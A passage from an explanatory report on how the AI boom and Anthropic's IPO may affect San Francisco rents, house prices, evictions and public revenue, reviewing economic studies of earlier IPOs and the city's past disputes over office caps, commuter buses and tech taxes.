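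Butler and colleagues object that stock market movements explained only 3.2% at most of the variation in which companies completed their IPOs, and that the market affects local economies in other ways, such as by making shareholders poorer. More than half of the companies that withdraw are bought by another company within a few years, so they are an odd stand-in for companies that stay independent. Cornaggia and colleagues answer that the link between market movements and IPO completion passes the usual statistical test of strength. They also tried market returns from other two-month periods, which almost never predicted local growth in the same direction.

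Both results can be true, since employees might buy homes near the office, raising prices there, while the company hires in other counties. That would be the worst combination for tenants, who would face higher prices nearby and fewer new jobs. But the harm to job growth was greatest in poor counties, and San Francisco is one of the richest in the country.

### Whether tech jobs make up for the rent

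The best-known case for welcoming tech companies comes from the economist Enrico Moretti. Engineers buy lunch, get haircuts and hire plumbers, which creates work for people nearby. Moretti's *Local Multipliers* (2010) estimated how many such jobs appear when a city gains a job in an industry that sells outside the city. To test whether the new jobs caused the others, he used the growth a city could expect from national trends in the industries it already had. A city full of aircraft factories, for example, gains jobs when the whole country builds more aircraft, regardless of local policy.

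Moretti found about 1.6 extra local jobs for each new manufacturing job and 2.5 for each skilled one. In a later book he put the figure for high-tech jobs at five, which politicians and companies have quoted ever since. Other economists have mostly found smaller numbers. Jasper van Dijk (2017) reworked Moretti's data with a revised method and found a lower multiplier. Timothy Bartik and Nathan Sotherland (2019) estimated that each new job typically creates less than one extra job. A forecast of five service jobs in San Francisco for every AI engineer would therefore be at the top of the range.

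Even a high multiplier doesn't account for the rent a new cook or plumber pays. In *The Effects of High-skilled Firm Entry on Incumbent Residents*, Qian and Tan (2021) consider wages and rents together. They studied 391 cases from 1990 to 2010 in which a large employer of highly skilled workers arrived in a U.S. location, and followed existing residents for 13 years. They compared residents near the new site with those farther away. Because companies pick promising locations, they also accounted for how close each person lived to other sites that such a company might have chosen.

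Qian and Tan then used a model of where people choose to live and work to combine changes in pay, rent and neighbourhood amenities into one measure of welfare. Highly skilled residents gained, especially homeowners. Less skilled homeowners gained less. Less skilled renters lost, by what they estimate was 0.2% of their earlier wages each year. For a renter on $80,000, that would be $160 a year.

In a later version, Tan and Qian estimate that when a company with 1,000 new employees enters a metropolitan area of 1.1 million people, existing residents together gain the equivalent of $25 million a year, or about $23 each. Less skilled renters within ten minutes of the site lose the most.

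The loss from one company is small next to a normal rent increase, and a tenant who didn't notice it would have no reason to protest. But San Francisco has received hundreds of tech companies over several decades, and the same tenants may have lost a little each time. They can also see the new offices from their street. A city could in principle tax some of the $25 million and compensate the tenants, which is close to what supporters of taxes on tech companies propose. The estimated gains and losses depend heavily on the model, particularly on how much people value a new café or safer street compared with lower rent.

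Zhao (2024) found a similar split around technology companies that went public. Wages rose for both skilled and less skilled workers nearby, but only the less skilled were displaced. Housing prices, rents and the number of homeless people also rose. Zhao estimated that an average IPO makes skilled workers in the area 20% more productive. That is a very large effect for one company going public, and a reason to treat the other estimates with some caution.

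### What new buildings do to the tenants next door

If wealth raises rents because people are competing for too few homes, building more should help keep rents down. Some San Francisco activists have argued that market-rate buildings, which have no rent subsidies or income limits for tenants, instead attract wealthier people, raise rents on the surrounding blocks and push out existing tenants.

The effect of new buildings on nearby rents is hard to measure because developers build where they expect rents to rise. Pennington (2021) used serious building fires to get around this. A fire makes new construction on that lot more likely and is usually unrelated to rent trends. Pennington matched fires and new construction in San Francisco since 2003 with old Craigslist rental ads and records of individuals' moves.

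Within 100 metres of a new market-rate building, rents were 2% lower than they would otherwise have been, and renters were 17% less likely to move to a poorer neighbourhood. Both effects disappeared by 1.5 kilometres. The activists were partly right, since lots within 100 metres were 29.5% more likely to have a net increase in richer residents, and renovations increased. But most of the newcomers did not push existing tenants out. Subsidised buildings had no measurable effect on displacement among the neighbours, though they help the people who live in them.

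Fires aren't perfectly random. Old wooden buildings burn more often, and some tenants suspect that landlords welcome the fires. The study also measures differences between blocks, so it can't show how far rents across the city would fall if San Francisco built ten times as many homes.

### The dispute over building limits

Pennington's results are compatible with those of Louie, Mondragon and Wieland, who found that building constraints don't explain why prices rose faster in some American cities than in others. Pennington measured what happens to rents once a building exists. Louie and colleagues agree that extra homes lower prices, and doubt only that cities with stricter rules or less land respond differently when demand rises.

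The result would be misleading only if constrained cities had some offsetting luck, such as unusual improvements in construction productivity, whenever their incomes grew quickly. That seems unlikely to have gone on for decades.

*Frequently Asked Questions About and Comments On Supply Constraints Do Not Explain* (Louie, Mondragon and Wieland, 2025) illustrates its result by comparing San Francisco with Houston, which is famous for its loose building rules. From 2000 to 2020, house prices grew about 2.4% a year after inflation in San Francisco and 1% in Houston. Income per person grew 2.2% and 0.83% a year, respectively. Prices grew slightly faster than incomes in both cities, as one would expect if housing supply worked the same way in each.

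Critics think this gets cause and effect backwards. According to Econlib's *Never reason from a population change*, building constraints have already made California so expensive that few people move there. Louie and colleagues reply that they get the same result with income per person as with population. That is a good defence of their statistical estimates, but it is less convincing for San Francisco and Houston. If high prices keep out people on ordinary incomes, San Francisco's average income rises partly because housing is scarce, and comparing prices with average incomes hides the shortage.

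At the same rate of income growth, house prices rose somewhat more in cities with constrained housing supply. Salim Furth took this as support for the standard view that supply constraints raise prices. Louie and colleagues replied that if supply were the reason, those cities should also have added fewer homes, and that matching the data would require implausibly large supply shocks. They think people in those cities were paying more for quality, including pleasant locations.

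Louie, Mondragon and colleagues (2026) develop that idea in *Quality, Inequality and Understanding Housing Markets*, with a model that fits AI wealth unusually well. Suppose every household in a city wins a lottery and nobody moves in or out. They all want better homes, so prices rise, but the city needs no more homes because the number of households hasn't changed. An economist who looked only at the number of homes would wrongly conclude that something was preventing construction. Louie and colleagues suggest that income growth among Bay Area tech workers could be a case of this. If instead only the rich can win, more rich people move in, prices rise, poorer residents leave, and the population can even shrink.

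According to this model, building more small apartments would do little to cool the market for large houses in the best neighbourhoods, although it could still help the people who live in the apartments. But "quality" in the model includes location, and zoning rules often prevent apartment buildings in the most desirable locations, so some of what the economists attribute to demand for quality may be the effect of limits on building.

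The argument is now part of local politics. 48 Hills, a San Francisco news site, described the original finding as directly contradicting the theory behind years of state housing policy. If the finding is right, income growth at law firms or banks would raise housing prices just as income growth at AI companies does.

### From a $131 million offering to a $93.5 billion one

No comparable study of AI companies seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so any estimate for Anthropic has to start from much smaller companies. The average IPO in *Cash to Spend* raised about $131 million, and Anthropic's raised roughly 700 times as much. The 0.8% listing effect cannot plausibly grow in proportion, because that would raise home prices within ten miles by more than 500%.

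Butler and colleagues' county estimates imply a far smaller effect. They find that doubling an IPO's proceeds adds about $1,228 a year to the value of an expensive home over the following two years. Anthropic's $93.5 billion is about nine doublings of their $180 million average, which implies an increase of about $11,000 a year, or 1.9% of the value of a $590,000 home. But the same study also estimates 41 jobs for every extra $10 million, which would mean about 383,000 jobs from Anthropic's IPO, around half as many as San Francisco has now. None of these figures is a sensible forecast, but they show how much the answer depends on how local effects are assumed to grow with IPO size, which the older data can't test at this scale.

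Proceeds are also a poor measure of what employees can spend, especially here, since nearly all the money went to the company. The number of likely buyers is a better guide. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, about nine times the roughly 600 at the median company in Butler and colleagues' data. Each employee is much richer, but someone with $40 million is more likely to buy one or two very good homes than to buy 40 times as many as someone with $1 million. The older studies and the quality model both suggest that the listing will affect the top of the market most, and that any effect on ordinary rents will be smaller and slower.

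The effect may also have started long before the listing, because employees already knew from Anthropic's private funding rounds that they were rich. The Diff, a newsletter about finance and technology, similarly argues that Facebook began to affect Bay Area housing in 2005, when its early team rented a house for the summer. It says that employing tens of thousands of people there has mattered more than creating a few thousand millionaires on one day. A study that measures price jumps around an IPO will miss most of these effects.

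Measuring the effect of Anthropic's IPO in the same way will be difficult even once the data exist. Four more scheduled releases of shares fall within the 90 days after the listing, which run until mid-February 2027, so researchers won't be able to separate the effect of being rich from the effect of being able to sell. OpenAI may also file or list soon afterwards. A ten-mile circle around an office in downtown San Francisco covers the entire city, so the comparison area would be the outer parts of neighbouring counties, where many tech employees also live. If AI money raises prices across the whole Bay Area, comparing homes near the office with homes farther away will understate the effect. Comparing San Francisco with other cities avoids that problem, but researchers would again have to rule out the other ways in which San Francisco is different.

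## What the current boom has done to San Francisco's housing and public budgets

San Francisco rents began rising sharply more than a year before Anthropic listed its shares. The most widely quoted figures come from Zumper, a rental site, and cover asking rents, the prices landlords advertise for vacant apartments. Zumper's median for a one-bedroom was $3,415 in August 2025, up 13.3% in a year, according to Axios' *AI hiring spree pushes San Francisco rents to pre-pandemic levels*. By the following March it was $3,790, according to KTVU's *Rent for one-bedroom apartments in this Bay Area city jumped 18%* (2026). At the start of June, *San Francisco Rents Spike 22% in a Year* (Maglione, 2026) reported that the median had passed $4,000 for the first time. In November it was $4,410, up 26% in a year, and the two-bedroom median of $6,620 was the highest in the country, according to *加州4城市躋身全美十大租金最高城市*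 (Wang, 2026) in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao.

Based on the August 2025 growth rate, the median one-bedroom rent was about $3,010 in August 2024, so it rose about 46% in 27 months.

Some of that increase was a recovery from the pandemic, when people left the city and rents collapsed. Zumper's median one-bedroom rent had been about $3,500 at its earlier peak. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between early 2020 and late 2025, so that peak equals about $4,400 in late-2025 dollars. After inflation, a one-bedroom costs roughly what it did before the pandemic, but tenants who moved in during the slump face higher rents if they now have to find another place.

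### Why the rent figures differ

Other companies also put San Francisco at or near the top of the country for rent growth, but their estimates are lower. Apartment List's *San Francisco Rent Report* (2026) gives 16.9% for the year to May 2026, compared with Zumper's 22%. Bisnow's *While U.S. Apartment Rents Stall, San Francisco Market Accelerates* cites an Apartments.com figure of 8.4% for early 2026. Yardi Matrix's *San Francisco Multifamily Market Report* (2026) gives 4.5%, which was still the fastest growth among the 30 large metropolitan areas it tracks.

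Much of the gap comes from the areas covered. Zumper and Apartment List report on the city, while Yardi's figure covers the metropolitan area, where many apartments are far from any AI company's office. The three sources also track different apartments. Yardi follows larger, professionally managed buildings. Zumper reports the median advertised rent, which rises when more expensive apartments come onto the market, even if no landlord has charged more for the same unit. Apartment List tries to avoid this by comparing rents for the same apartments over time, so its 16.9% is the better guide to how the rent changed on a typical vacant apartment in the city.

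*The AI boom made San Francisco so crowded* (Hong, 2026) cites Zillow data for an average asking rent of $4,600 in the metropolitan area, up more than $1,000 in a year. This widely repeated figure looks wrong, because an increase that large, though plausible for the city, is hard to reconcile with any other estimate for the whole region.

None of these companies measures what existing tenants pay. Most San Francisco renters did not sign a new lease in 2026, and rent control limited rent increases for many of them.

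The autumn drop in tech shares had no visible effect on San Francisco rents by the end of November. Zumper's median one-bedroom rent for the city fell 0.5% that month, but Apartment List's *National Rent Report* shows a 0.6% fall nationwide and notes that November is usually the slowest month for rentals. Anthropic's IPO came too late in the month for the November figures to show much of its effect.

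### House prices turned later

In September 2025, San Francisco home prices were back at 2018 levels, even as rents climbed (Malone Méndez, 2025). The median house price then reached a record $2.15 million in spring 2026. An agent quoted by Maglione said the boom began in September and October.

The headline housing figures also measure different things. Redfin's June median of $1.72 million includes condominiums, which are cheaper than houses. The local association of realtors' figure of about $3 million is an average for single-family homes, and a few mansions raise an average far more than a median. The brokerage Compass reported a 17% annual rise in single-family prices in August. A month later, Michigan Public's *AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'*, a reprint of an NPR story, cited a 25% rise for the median home, also from Compass.

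Compass also counted 44 homes that sold in June for at least $1 million above the asking price. These premiums are a poor measure of prices because San Francisco agents often set asking prices low to attract bids. Resale prices are more informative. One house in the Marina district sold for $4.9 million this spring, 44% more than its owner had paid two years earlier, after five all-cash offers led to an auction.

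The increases have been largest at the top of the market, as the studies of earlier IPOs would predict. Sales of homes above $5 million rose 69% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, and Compass's economist said in September that the price spikes were still concentrated in a few upscale neighbourhoods.

Down payments offer some evidence that wealth, not just high salaries, is behind this. La Vie Zine's *AI wealth is already changing San Francisco's housing market* (2026), a reprint of a Yahoo Finance article, cites an analysis by the listings site Realtor.com which found that the median buyer in the three counties with the most AI employers now puts down 25% of the price, up from 20% or 21% between 2020 and 2022. In nearby counties with fewer AI employers, the figure has stayed at 20%. On the region's median home, the extra five points come to more than $60,000. But the increase began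 just before AI came into wide use in 2023, so older tech fortunes must explain part of it.

### Few new homes and few new jobs

The metropolitan area gained more than 10,000 apartments in 2024, an unusually good year, but only 3,828 in the first nine months of 2025, according to Yardi Matrix's *San Francisco Multifamily Market Report* (2025). A Zillow economist quoted by Axios estimated the shortage at about 140,000 homes. In December 2025 San Francisco adopted a zoning plan that allows taller buildings in more neighbourhoods, and Mayor Daniel Lurie said he was aiming for 36,200 new homes by 2031. Even if developers build all of them, few will be ready in time to affect rents during this boom.

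The metropolitan area lost 9,700 jobs in the year to July 2025, while rents were already rising fast. By spring 2026 it was gaining jobs again, but only 10,000 to 15,000 a year, growth of about half a percent. Ted Egan, the city's chief economist, called it a mystery that San Francisco could have "such a hot housing market when you have such a cold labor market."

Egan suggested that prices can jump if some people move in, nobody moves out and builders add nothing. In the lottery model that Louie, Mondragon and colleagues proposed, prices can also rise because the same number of workers become much richer and bid more for the same homes. Agents' accounts support both explanations. They describe newcomers in their twenties who can pay $10,000 a month in rent, and wealthy house-hunters who rent while they search, which leaves fewer apartments for everyone else.

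San Francisco's rising rents have several other possible causes, some easier to rule out than others. Carbonaro (2026), in *US rents rise for first time in more than three years*, names mortgage rates above 7% as the main factor pushing up rents nationally, because they stop renters from buying. But rates are the same nationwide, and national rents rose only 0.1% in the year to October. Decades of low construction help explain why new demand raises San Francisco's rents so much, but not why rents rose faster in 2025, right after a good year for building.

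The effect of return-to-office rules is harder to separate from that of AI, because the rules brought tech workers back to the city over the same months and some of the companies that imposed them are AI companies. Apartments that had stood empty since the pandemic were also filling up, which would have raised rents somewhat even without an AI boom.

The timing and location of San Francisco's rent increases make it likely that AI money contributed, but nobody has measured how much. Comparisons with San Jose are inconclusive. Realtor.com found almost the same annual rise in October in both places, 6.3% in San Francisco and 6.2% in San Jose, which would suggest a cause shared by the whole tech industry. In Zumper's November figures, one-bedroom rents were up 26% in San Francisco and 7.5% in San Jose, which would suggest a cause particular to San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their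 headquarters. The comparison is also limited because San Jose, with Nvidia and Google nearby, has plenty of AI wealth too.

### Eviction notices and evictions

Landlords have also been trying to remove more tenants. The San Francisco Rent Board's *2025-2026 Rent Board Annual Report on Eviction Notices* (2026) counts 1,488 notices between March 2025 and February 2026, up 44% from 1,033 a year earlier. Landlords must file most notices with the Rent Board, the city agency that administers rent control, but filing is optional for notices over unpaid rent. These voluntary filings rose from 284 to 415, which may mean only that more landlords chose to file. Required filings also rose 43%, from 749 to 1,073, so voluntary filings don't account for the whole increase.

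After receiving an eviction notice, a tenant may fix the problem, fight the case or leave. If the tenant stays, the landlord can sue, and if the landlord wins, sheriff's deputies can carry out a lockout. The Frisc (2026), a local news site, collected figures for notices, lawsuits and lockouts.

| Stage | Earlier period | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notices filed with the Rent Board | 920 (2024) | 1,495 | no figure |
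| Eviction lawsuits | about 3,070 (July 2023 to June 2024) | 3,654 | 1,762 by 26 June |
| Sheriff's lockouts | 819 (2024) | 924 | 436 |

Lawsuits outnumber notices because most cases concern unpaid rent. The increase gets smaller at each stage, from about 62% for notices to 19% for lawsuits and 13% for lockouts. In the first half of 2026, lockouts ran slightly below the 2025 pace. San Francisco has nearly 260,000 renter households, so the 2025 lockouts affected about one in 280. Many more tenants probably left earlier in the process, but no agency counts them.

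Two accusations against tenants, breaking the rental agreement and causing a nuisance, account for 297 of the 324 additional required notices. The three main categories of "no-fault" notices, in which the landlord doesn't accuse the tenant of anything, rose only from 224 to 241 in total. These categories cover owners moving in, major building work and withdrawing a building from the rental market. One might expect a larger increase in no-fault notices if landlords were clearing out rent-controlled tenants to charge AI workers more.

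Those accusations are partly a matter of judgement, and tenant lawyers say some landlords make them in bad faith. Landlords have more reason to do so when market rents are far above controlled ones. The records don't include the landlord's motive, the old rent or who moved in next, so they can't show how often this happens. Notices were also rising before rents rose sharply, from 745 in 2023 to 920 in 2024, and the 2025 total was still well below the 2,173 of 2016, when the AI industry was small.

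City officials have still treated rents as an emergency. On 29 October 2026, Lurie signed two tenant laws, which KQED's *San Francisco Is Bringing in New Tenant Protections* describes. One changes how much rent a tenant must owe before a landlord can begin an eviction, and the other requires landlords to advertise the full price of a home, including fees.

### Who is squeezed

People who have to move are hit hardest. A one-bedroom at $4,410 a month costs $52,920 a year. A tenant would need to earn $176,400 to keep rent within the common guideline of 30% of income. A renter earning $80,000 would have to spend about two-thirds of their income on rent.

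Rent-controlled tenants avoid that price only if they stay where they are. The head of leasing at one apartment agency told NPR that a teacher, service worker or family who needs to move becomes "financially trapped in place." In the same story, other applicants twice bid up the rent on an apartment by $500 before a couple who work in health care had seen it. The couple wanted two bedrooms because both work from home, but settled for one.

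Well-paid tech workers are struggling too. Hong interviewed a software engineer at Meta who earns nearly $200,000, shares a $4,600 apartment south of the city and had just accepted a 9.9% rent increase. Meta is itself a rich company that builds AI, so the industry has losers as well as winners. The boom has favored people whose shares have multiplied in value over people who live on a salary, even a large one. Tenant advocates also report middle-class residents facing eviction after tech layoffs.

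This group's frustration matters politically because the group is larger and better educated than the low-income renters usually covered in displacement studies. But an engineer who hopes to join Anthropic may want cheaper housing without wanting to tax or restrain AI companies.

### What the state collects

California's state government has gained far more from the boom than San Francisco's city government has. In November 2025 the Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO), the legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, credited the rise in AI stocks with about $11 billion in extra tax revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Stock Gains Boost California Revenue by $11 Billion* (2025). Almost all of it went to school spending and reserves that the state constitution requires when revenue rises. The LAO still expected a deficit of about $18 billion.

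A year later the outlook was better but fragile. *The 2027-28 Budget* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026) forecasts a deficit of just $2 billion at the end of that budget year and larger ones after that. The office attributes the improvement mainly to AI stocks and budget cuts. Income tax collections had grown at twice their normal rate for three years. The office thinks the stock boom looks like a speculative bubble, and estimates that a crash in 2027 would produce deficits of more than $30 billion a year. *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026) puts the figure at $35 billion by 2028–29.

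Anthropic's IPO added about $1 billion to California's income tax withholding in November 2026, according to a Legislative Analyst's Office estimate cited in *IPO helps state income taxes soar in November* (Sisney, 2026). Employers withhold this tax from pay, including pay in stock. Total income tax collections that month were $2.2 billion above the budget forecast.

One billion dollars is less than many people expected. Facebook's 2012 IPO brought the state $1.3 billion when the company was worth $104 billion, less than a tenth of Anthropic's value. The Next Web's *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs* explains why IPOs now bring in less tax relative to a company's value. Some companies now give staff shares that become taxable while the company is still private, and many employees have already sold some in company-arranged sales, so the state collected part of the tax years ago.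 Other employees borrow against their shares instead of selling, which delays the tax.

Much of the tax on Anthropic employees' equity may be still to come. California makes employers withhold 10.23% from stock pay, so $1 billion in tax implies about $10 billion in income, or around 4% of the $235 billion that employees' equity was worth at the IPO price. How much California collects on the rest depends on the share price, when employees exercise and sell, and whether they still live in the state.

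### What reaches the city

Suppose an Anthropic employee in San Francisco who already earns more than $1 million a year receives another $100 in stock pay. Federal income and Medicare taxes take about $39, and California's income tax takes about $13. The employee keeps about $47, and the city receives nothing. California spends its $13 across the whole state.

The city's share depends on how the employee uses the $47. If the employee spends it all on shopping in San Francisco, the city's basic share of the sales tax is about 47 cents. If the employee puts it towards a house that costs more than $10 million, the seller pays a 5.5% transfer tax, or about $2.60 on the $47. The buyer then owes property tax of about 1% a year, which the city shares with schools and other local bodies. If the employee leaves the money in an investment account, the city gets nothing.

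Because the state limits property tax, rising prices don't help the city much until homes change hands. In June, agents reported that many owners were waiting to sell until after the IPOs, hoping for a better price.

The city taxes AI companies directly, but it has reduced its reliance on payroll-based taxes, which would have captured stock pay. It phased out its payroll tax in favour of the gross receipts tax, and in 2024 voters passed Proposition M, which further reduced the weight of payroll in the formula. Earlier proposals aimed at tech companies and IPOs had failed. As a result, the city controller's office expects only a modest bump in revenue from direct taxes, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Egan defended the tradeoff, arguing that the big payroll tax was one reason companies had been shrinking in the city. The city gave up revenue to keep companies that could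 leave, which is close to what Peterson predicted.

It is therefore surprising that *AI IPO boom set to transform San Francisco* (Pena, 2026) reports that Egan expected the IPOs to generate more than $10 billion "for the city" within months. The number appears only in the reporter's paraphrase. In the direct quotations, Egan says each IPO will be more than ten times bigger than any before it and describes the transfer and property taxes.

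If the $10 billion figure is right, it must describe money flowing into the local economy, most of which would go to people who sell houses and services to the newly rich. It cannot be tax revenue. At 5.5%, the transfer tax would raise that much only if people sold about $182 billion worth of property at more than $10 million each, the equivalent of about 18,000 houses at $10 million. Egan also told Mission Local the same month that the windfall would do little for the budget.

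San Francisco's deficit is on course to reach nearly $1 billion by the end of the decade. Closing it with the transfer tax alone would take around 1,800 extra sales of $10 million homes every year. The tax also applies to sales of office buildings, which may increase as AI companies lease more space, but more than a third of the city's offices were still empty at the end of 2025.

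## How earlier tech booms changed local rules

Long before AI arrived, San Franciscans were campaigning against the industries that brought large numbers of well-paid workers to their city. Their targets have included office towers, internet start-ups, commuter buses and executive pay. The table compares the best-known disputes in San Francisco and elsewhere.

| Dispute | Main objection | What people sought | Did they get it? | Did it last? | Did it change the technology? |
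| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco office cap, 1986 | Crowding, housing costs, loss of neighbourhood character | Yearly limit on new offices | Yes, after four defeats | Yes | No |
| Dot-com protests, 2000 | Displacement of tenants, artists and nonprofits | Tighter office limits | Narrowly lost the vote, then won a new board | Temporary limits, later a rezoning | No |
| Twitter tax break, 2011 | Tax on share options (the company's objection) | Exemption from payroll tax | Yes | Expired in 2019 | No |
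| Commuter buses, 2013–14 | Rents, private use of public stops | Fees, fewer stops or no buses | Permits and fees | Yes | No |
| Tech tax, 2016 | Homelessness, housing costs | Payroll tax on tech companies | No | – | No |
| Homelessness tax, 2018 | Homelessness | Tax on large companies | Yes | Yes, with new rates in 2024 | No |
| Stock-compensation tax, 2019 | New IPO wealth | Higher tax on stock pay | No, withdrawn | – | No |
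| Executive pay tax, 2020 | Pay gaps | Tax on companies with highly paid bosses | Yes | Rates cut by about 80% in 2024 | No |
| Facial recognition, 2019 | Surveillance, racial bias | Ban on use by city departments | Yes | Yes, with gaps | Only the city's own use |
| Robotaxis, 2023–24 | Safety, blocked streets | City control, a tax | No | – | Yes, but the state acted |
| Seattle head tax, 2018 | Homelessness, housing costs | Tax per employee | Yes | Four weeks | No |
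| Seattle payroll tax, 2020 | Housing costs, budget needs | Tax on high salaries | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon in Queens, 2019 | Subsidies, rents, labour rights | No headquarters | Yes | Amazon grew elsewhere in the city | No |
| Google in Berlin, 2018 | Rents, surveillance | No campus | Yes | Google kept its other Berlin offices | No |

### Fifteen years to win an office cap

San Francisco's office space more than doubled between 1965 and 1982, and opponents of the new towers started putting building limits on the ballot. They lost with 37% of the vote in 1971, 43% in 1972, 46% in 1979 and 49.4% in 1983. In 1986 they won with 51.4%, although developers outspent them four to one. SPUR's *Proposition M and the Downtown Growth Battle* (1999) is an account from the winning side by Brad Paul, who helped found the group behind the last three campaigns.

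San Francisco's Proposition M of 1986 limited how much large office space the city could approve each year. The limit began at 475,000 square feet, about the size of the Transamerica Pyramid, and was to return to an earlier level of 950,000 once the city had worked off a backlog of approved towers.

Campaigners argued that new office towers would add to the demand for housing. They calculated that a million square feet of offices, at 268 square feet per worker, would bring 3,731 new workers, and assumed that about half would want to live in the city. They also argued that the towers cost the city more than they brought in. A study for the planning department found in 1979 that downtown might cost the city up to 25% more than it generated in revenue, while one for the Chamber of Commerce found that revenue exceeded costs by 50% to 60%. The Chamber's study counted only the cost of services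 delivered downtown, so it left out schools and the general hospital. When one campaigner added a share of those, the cost rose from $36 million to $94 million, almost double the revenue. Any estimate of whether AI companies cover their costs to a city also depends on which services are counted.

In 1981 the city began charging office developers a housing fee without a public vote, partly because the campaigners were threatening to put one on the ballot.

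The cap has lasted because, under the San Francisco Planning Code's *Sunset Clause*, only voters can amend or repeal it. For long periods it had little effect because unused space carries over from year to year. SPUR's *Limits on Office Development* (2020) concludes that the cap probably wasn't a major constraint until the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. It constrained development again in September 2019, when developers had applied to build more than 6 million square feet of large offices and the city had less than 25,000 square feet left to allocate.

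In March 2020, San Francisco voters passed Proposition E, which lowers the city's cap on large office approvals after a year in which it misses its affordable housing target. SPUR, an urban policy group, had opposed the measure because blocking offices doesn't add homes and office developers pay fees that help fund affordable housing. The pandemic emptied the city's offices within weeks, so there was no office boom for the new rule to limit.

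### The dot-com vote and the bust

By 2000, internet companies were spreading into the Mission District and other neighbourhoods where artists, nonprofits and Latino families rented cheaply. Developers got around the office cap by building "live-work lofts", which didn't count as offices. Proposition L of 2000 would have counted them as offices and suspended or banned new offices in several neighbourhoods.

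A San Francisco ballot measure to curb new offices was ahead on election night but lost by 1,278 votes once officials had counted the absentee ballots, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco Votes Down Curb on New Offices* (2000). Developers had paid for a $2.3 million campaign against it. Mayor Willie Brown's milder alternative lost by a much wider margin.

Five weeks later Brown lost his majority on the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. The Associated Press' *Anti-Growth Group Gains in San Francisco* (2000) described the runoff election as a referendum on the mayor's embrace of the dot-com economy. It was also the city's first election by district after years of citywide contests, and Who Rules America, a website on power and politics, attributes the progressive majority to the new districts. Opposition to dot-com growth and the switch to districts probably both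 mattered. Opponents of that growth had just narrowly lost a citywide vote, but they had overwhelming support in some districts, including the Mission's, and district elections allowed them to win seats there.

In July 2001, after the boom had ended, the new board temporarily halted large office projects, live-work lofts and housing with too few affordable units in the Mission. Permanent rules took most of the decade to negotiate. During that time, Beitel (2013) writes in *Rezoning the Eastern Neighborhoods in Early 2000s*, the movement's leaders became expert planners, absorbed in land use codes, and low-income residents became harder to mobilise once the immediate crisis had eased. The final plan required builders to make 15% of new homes affordable but reduced the land reserved for light industry, which the activists had wanted to protect.

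An AI crash could have the same effect. Opponents might win an election at the height of the boom but lose much of their support before they can write the rules.

### How the city gave up its tax on stock pay

In 2011 San Francisco taxed larger employers 1.5% of their payroll, including what employees made on share options, so a big IPO would have raised a company's tax bill. Twitter, then a fast-growing private company, wanted a bigger office and was considering a move to neighbouring San Mateo County.

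The San Francisco Controller's Office's *Payroll Expense Tax Exclusion in Central Market Street and Tenderloin Area* (2011) explains why Twitter's threat to leave San Francisco was credible. Investors had valued the company at $250 million in February 2009 and at more than $7 billion two years later, so the payroll tax on its employees' stock options could have reached tens of millions of dollars. Supervisors offered companies in a run-down part of Market Street up to six years without payroll tax on any pay they added.

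The controller's economists estimated that the deal would bring the city an extra $2.7 million a year in payroll tax over twenty years. They assumed that Twitter would stay only if it got the tax break, but admitted that they had no inside information. If Twitter would have stayed anyway, the city was giving up revenue unnecessarily.

Twitter stayed and the neighbourhood filled with tech offices. The tax break had cost about $70 million by the time it expired in May 2019, according to KQED's *'That's Just Really Sad'*. Ted Egan said it was hard to tell how much of the area's growth the tax break had caused, since companies such as Uber had moved nearby without qualifying. Supervisors complained that the companies had never delivered the community benefits they promised, partly because the law didn't specify any. Twitter, by then renamed X, closed its Market Street headquarters in 2024.

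After the tax break, the city moved further away from taxing stock pay. It added another exclusion for share options in 2011, and in 2012 voters agreed to gradually replace the payroll tax with a tax on gross receipts. In 2019, as Uber and Lyft were going public, Supervisor Gordon Mar proposed raising what remained of the payroll tax for companies that paid staff in stock. He later withdrew the proposal, according to Mission Local.

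If the full 1.5% tax still applied, it would eventually raise about $3.5 billion from the $235 billion of equity held by Anthropic's employees, assuming they all worked in San Francisco and the shares kept their IPO price. Many work elsewhere, so the total would be lower. But even a $1 billion tax bill would have given Anthropic a much stronger reason to leave than Twitter had.

### From rents to bus stops

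In December 2013, protesters began blocking the private buses that carried tech workers from San Francisco to offices in Silicon Valley. The buses used public stops without paying, but the protests were mainly about housing. An anti-eviction activist quoted in Planetizen's *The Downside of Removing Tech Buses from Neighborhoods* said that rents and evictions had risen near the stops. The buses may not have caused the increase, because companies put stops where their employees already wanted to live.

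The city responded with permits, first as a pilot in August 2014. By 2016, companies were paying $7.31 each time a bus stopped, sharing live location data and facing $250 fines for using restricted streets, according to KQED's *S.F.'s Google Bus Program Making Progress, Report Says*. Trips on small residential streets fell from 3,696 in April 2016 to 334 in August, a 91% drop reported in SFMTA's *Commuter Shuttle Mid-Program Evaluation and Hub Study Now Available*. (SFMTA is the city's transport agency.)

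Critics wanted the city to go further and move the buses to a few central hubs. A study estimated that this would cut ridership by 24% to 45% and put thousands more cars on the road each day. The city also couldn't force companies to cooperate. California licenses the buses, and an SFMTA spokesman said the agency had no authority to decide whether they could use the streets. Companies join the voluntary permit scheme to get access to the stops.

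The scheme was still running in 2023, when the fee was $8.60. SFCTA's *Commuter Shuttle Program* (2023) lists an average of 4,361 daily boardings in the city, down from 12,770 before the pandemic. It also puts the fees at the legal maximum, which covers only the cost of running the scheme, so none of the money could go to housing.

The protesters won lasting rules on bus stops, but most of them had been angry about rents, which were much harder for officials to regulate.

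### Taxing the companies

In 2016, San Francisco Supervisor Eric Mar proposed an extra 1.5% payroll tax on tech companies to pay for housing and homeless services. The city's economists expected it to raise $70 million to $140 million a year but warned that it would make housing less affordable on average. They reasoned that the tax would lower housing prices by reducing demand but would lower earnings by more. Supporters dismissed the analysis as theoretical. The proposal died in a committee of supervisors, so residents never voted on it (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Here's Why S.F. Residents Won't Be Voting on Taxing Tech Companies*).

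Two years later the Coalition on Homelessness collected signatures to put Proposition C, a tax on all large companies to pay for homeless services, on the ballot, so no committee could stop it. *San Francisco Voters Back 'Robin Hood' Tax On Business* (Laursen, 2018) lists rates of 0.175% to 0.69% on revenue above $50 million, with a 1.5% payroll tax instead for certain very large companies. The city expected the tax to raise $250 million to $300 million a year, far more than the 2016 proposal.

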